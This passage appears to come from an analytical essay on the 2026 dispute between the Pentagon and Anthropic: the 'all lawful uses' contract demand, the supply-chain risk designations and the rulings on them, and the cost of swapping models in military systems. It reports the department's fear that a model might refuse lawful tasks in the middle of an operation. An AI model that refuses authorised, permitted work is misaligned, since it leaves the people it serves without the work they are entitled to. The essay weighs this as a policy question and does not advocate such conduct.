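A unit that depends on a supplier also depends on the supplier's terms. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. After falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of firms cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026, by Kane and Chaudhry's count. The news report they cite gives the number as seven, perhaps because it leaves out the firm that already had clearance.

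In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its usage restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon holds that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private companies shouldn't dictate military operations. On this view, elected governments and the law already set the limits. A commander also needs to know that a tool won't refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. The January strategy had already required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI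 services.

Anthropic accepts that the military must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the company says its two exceptions concern broad areas of use, and that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier may know weaknesses in its model that a buyer hasn't found, so its warning is relevant evidence about the limits of safe use. However, evidence about reliability can't settle who should have the final decision.

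In early March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

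On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said the company's good intentions made no difference under that law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

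The two courts considered different laws, but their findings also point to two different technical risks. A supplier without access to a deployed model can't secretly change it, and a unit can test that model for unwanted refusals. Those tests can't show for certain how the next version will behave, because the supplier will train it where the unit can't observe. This applies to every outside supplier, whatever its terms. A contract that permits all lawful uses also doesn't guarantee that the model will perform them well.

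### Replacing one model with another

The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so replacing the products involved more than connecting another model. Military Times reports that some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The withdrawal took about seven months, so some replacements may have been easier than he expected, or some work may have moved before certification was complete. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened.

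If the summary tool's supplier changed, the stored questions, the scoring rules and the results for unaided analysts would remain valid, and security evidence for the surrounding software might still apply. The old model's error rate, the analyst trial and the results of simulated attacks would no longer apply, because the new model could fail in different places. The prompts would also need retesting, since wording that made one model cautious might make another leave out important reports.

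Modular interfaces make it easier to plug in a new model, but it may still behave differently from the old one. A unit can prepare for a switch by keeping a second supplier's model installed and testing it on the same questions. This takes nearly twice as much evaluation time, and the two models could share a weakness. But if a contract ends or a new version fails its tests, the unit has a replacement whose errors it has already measured.
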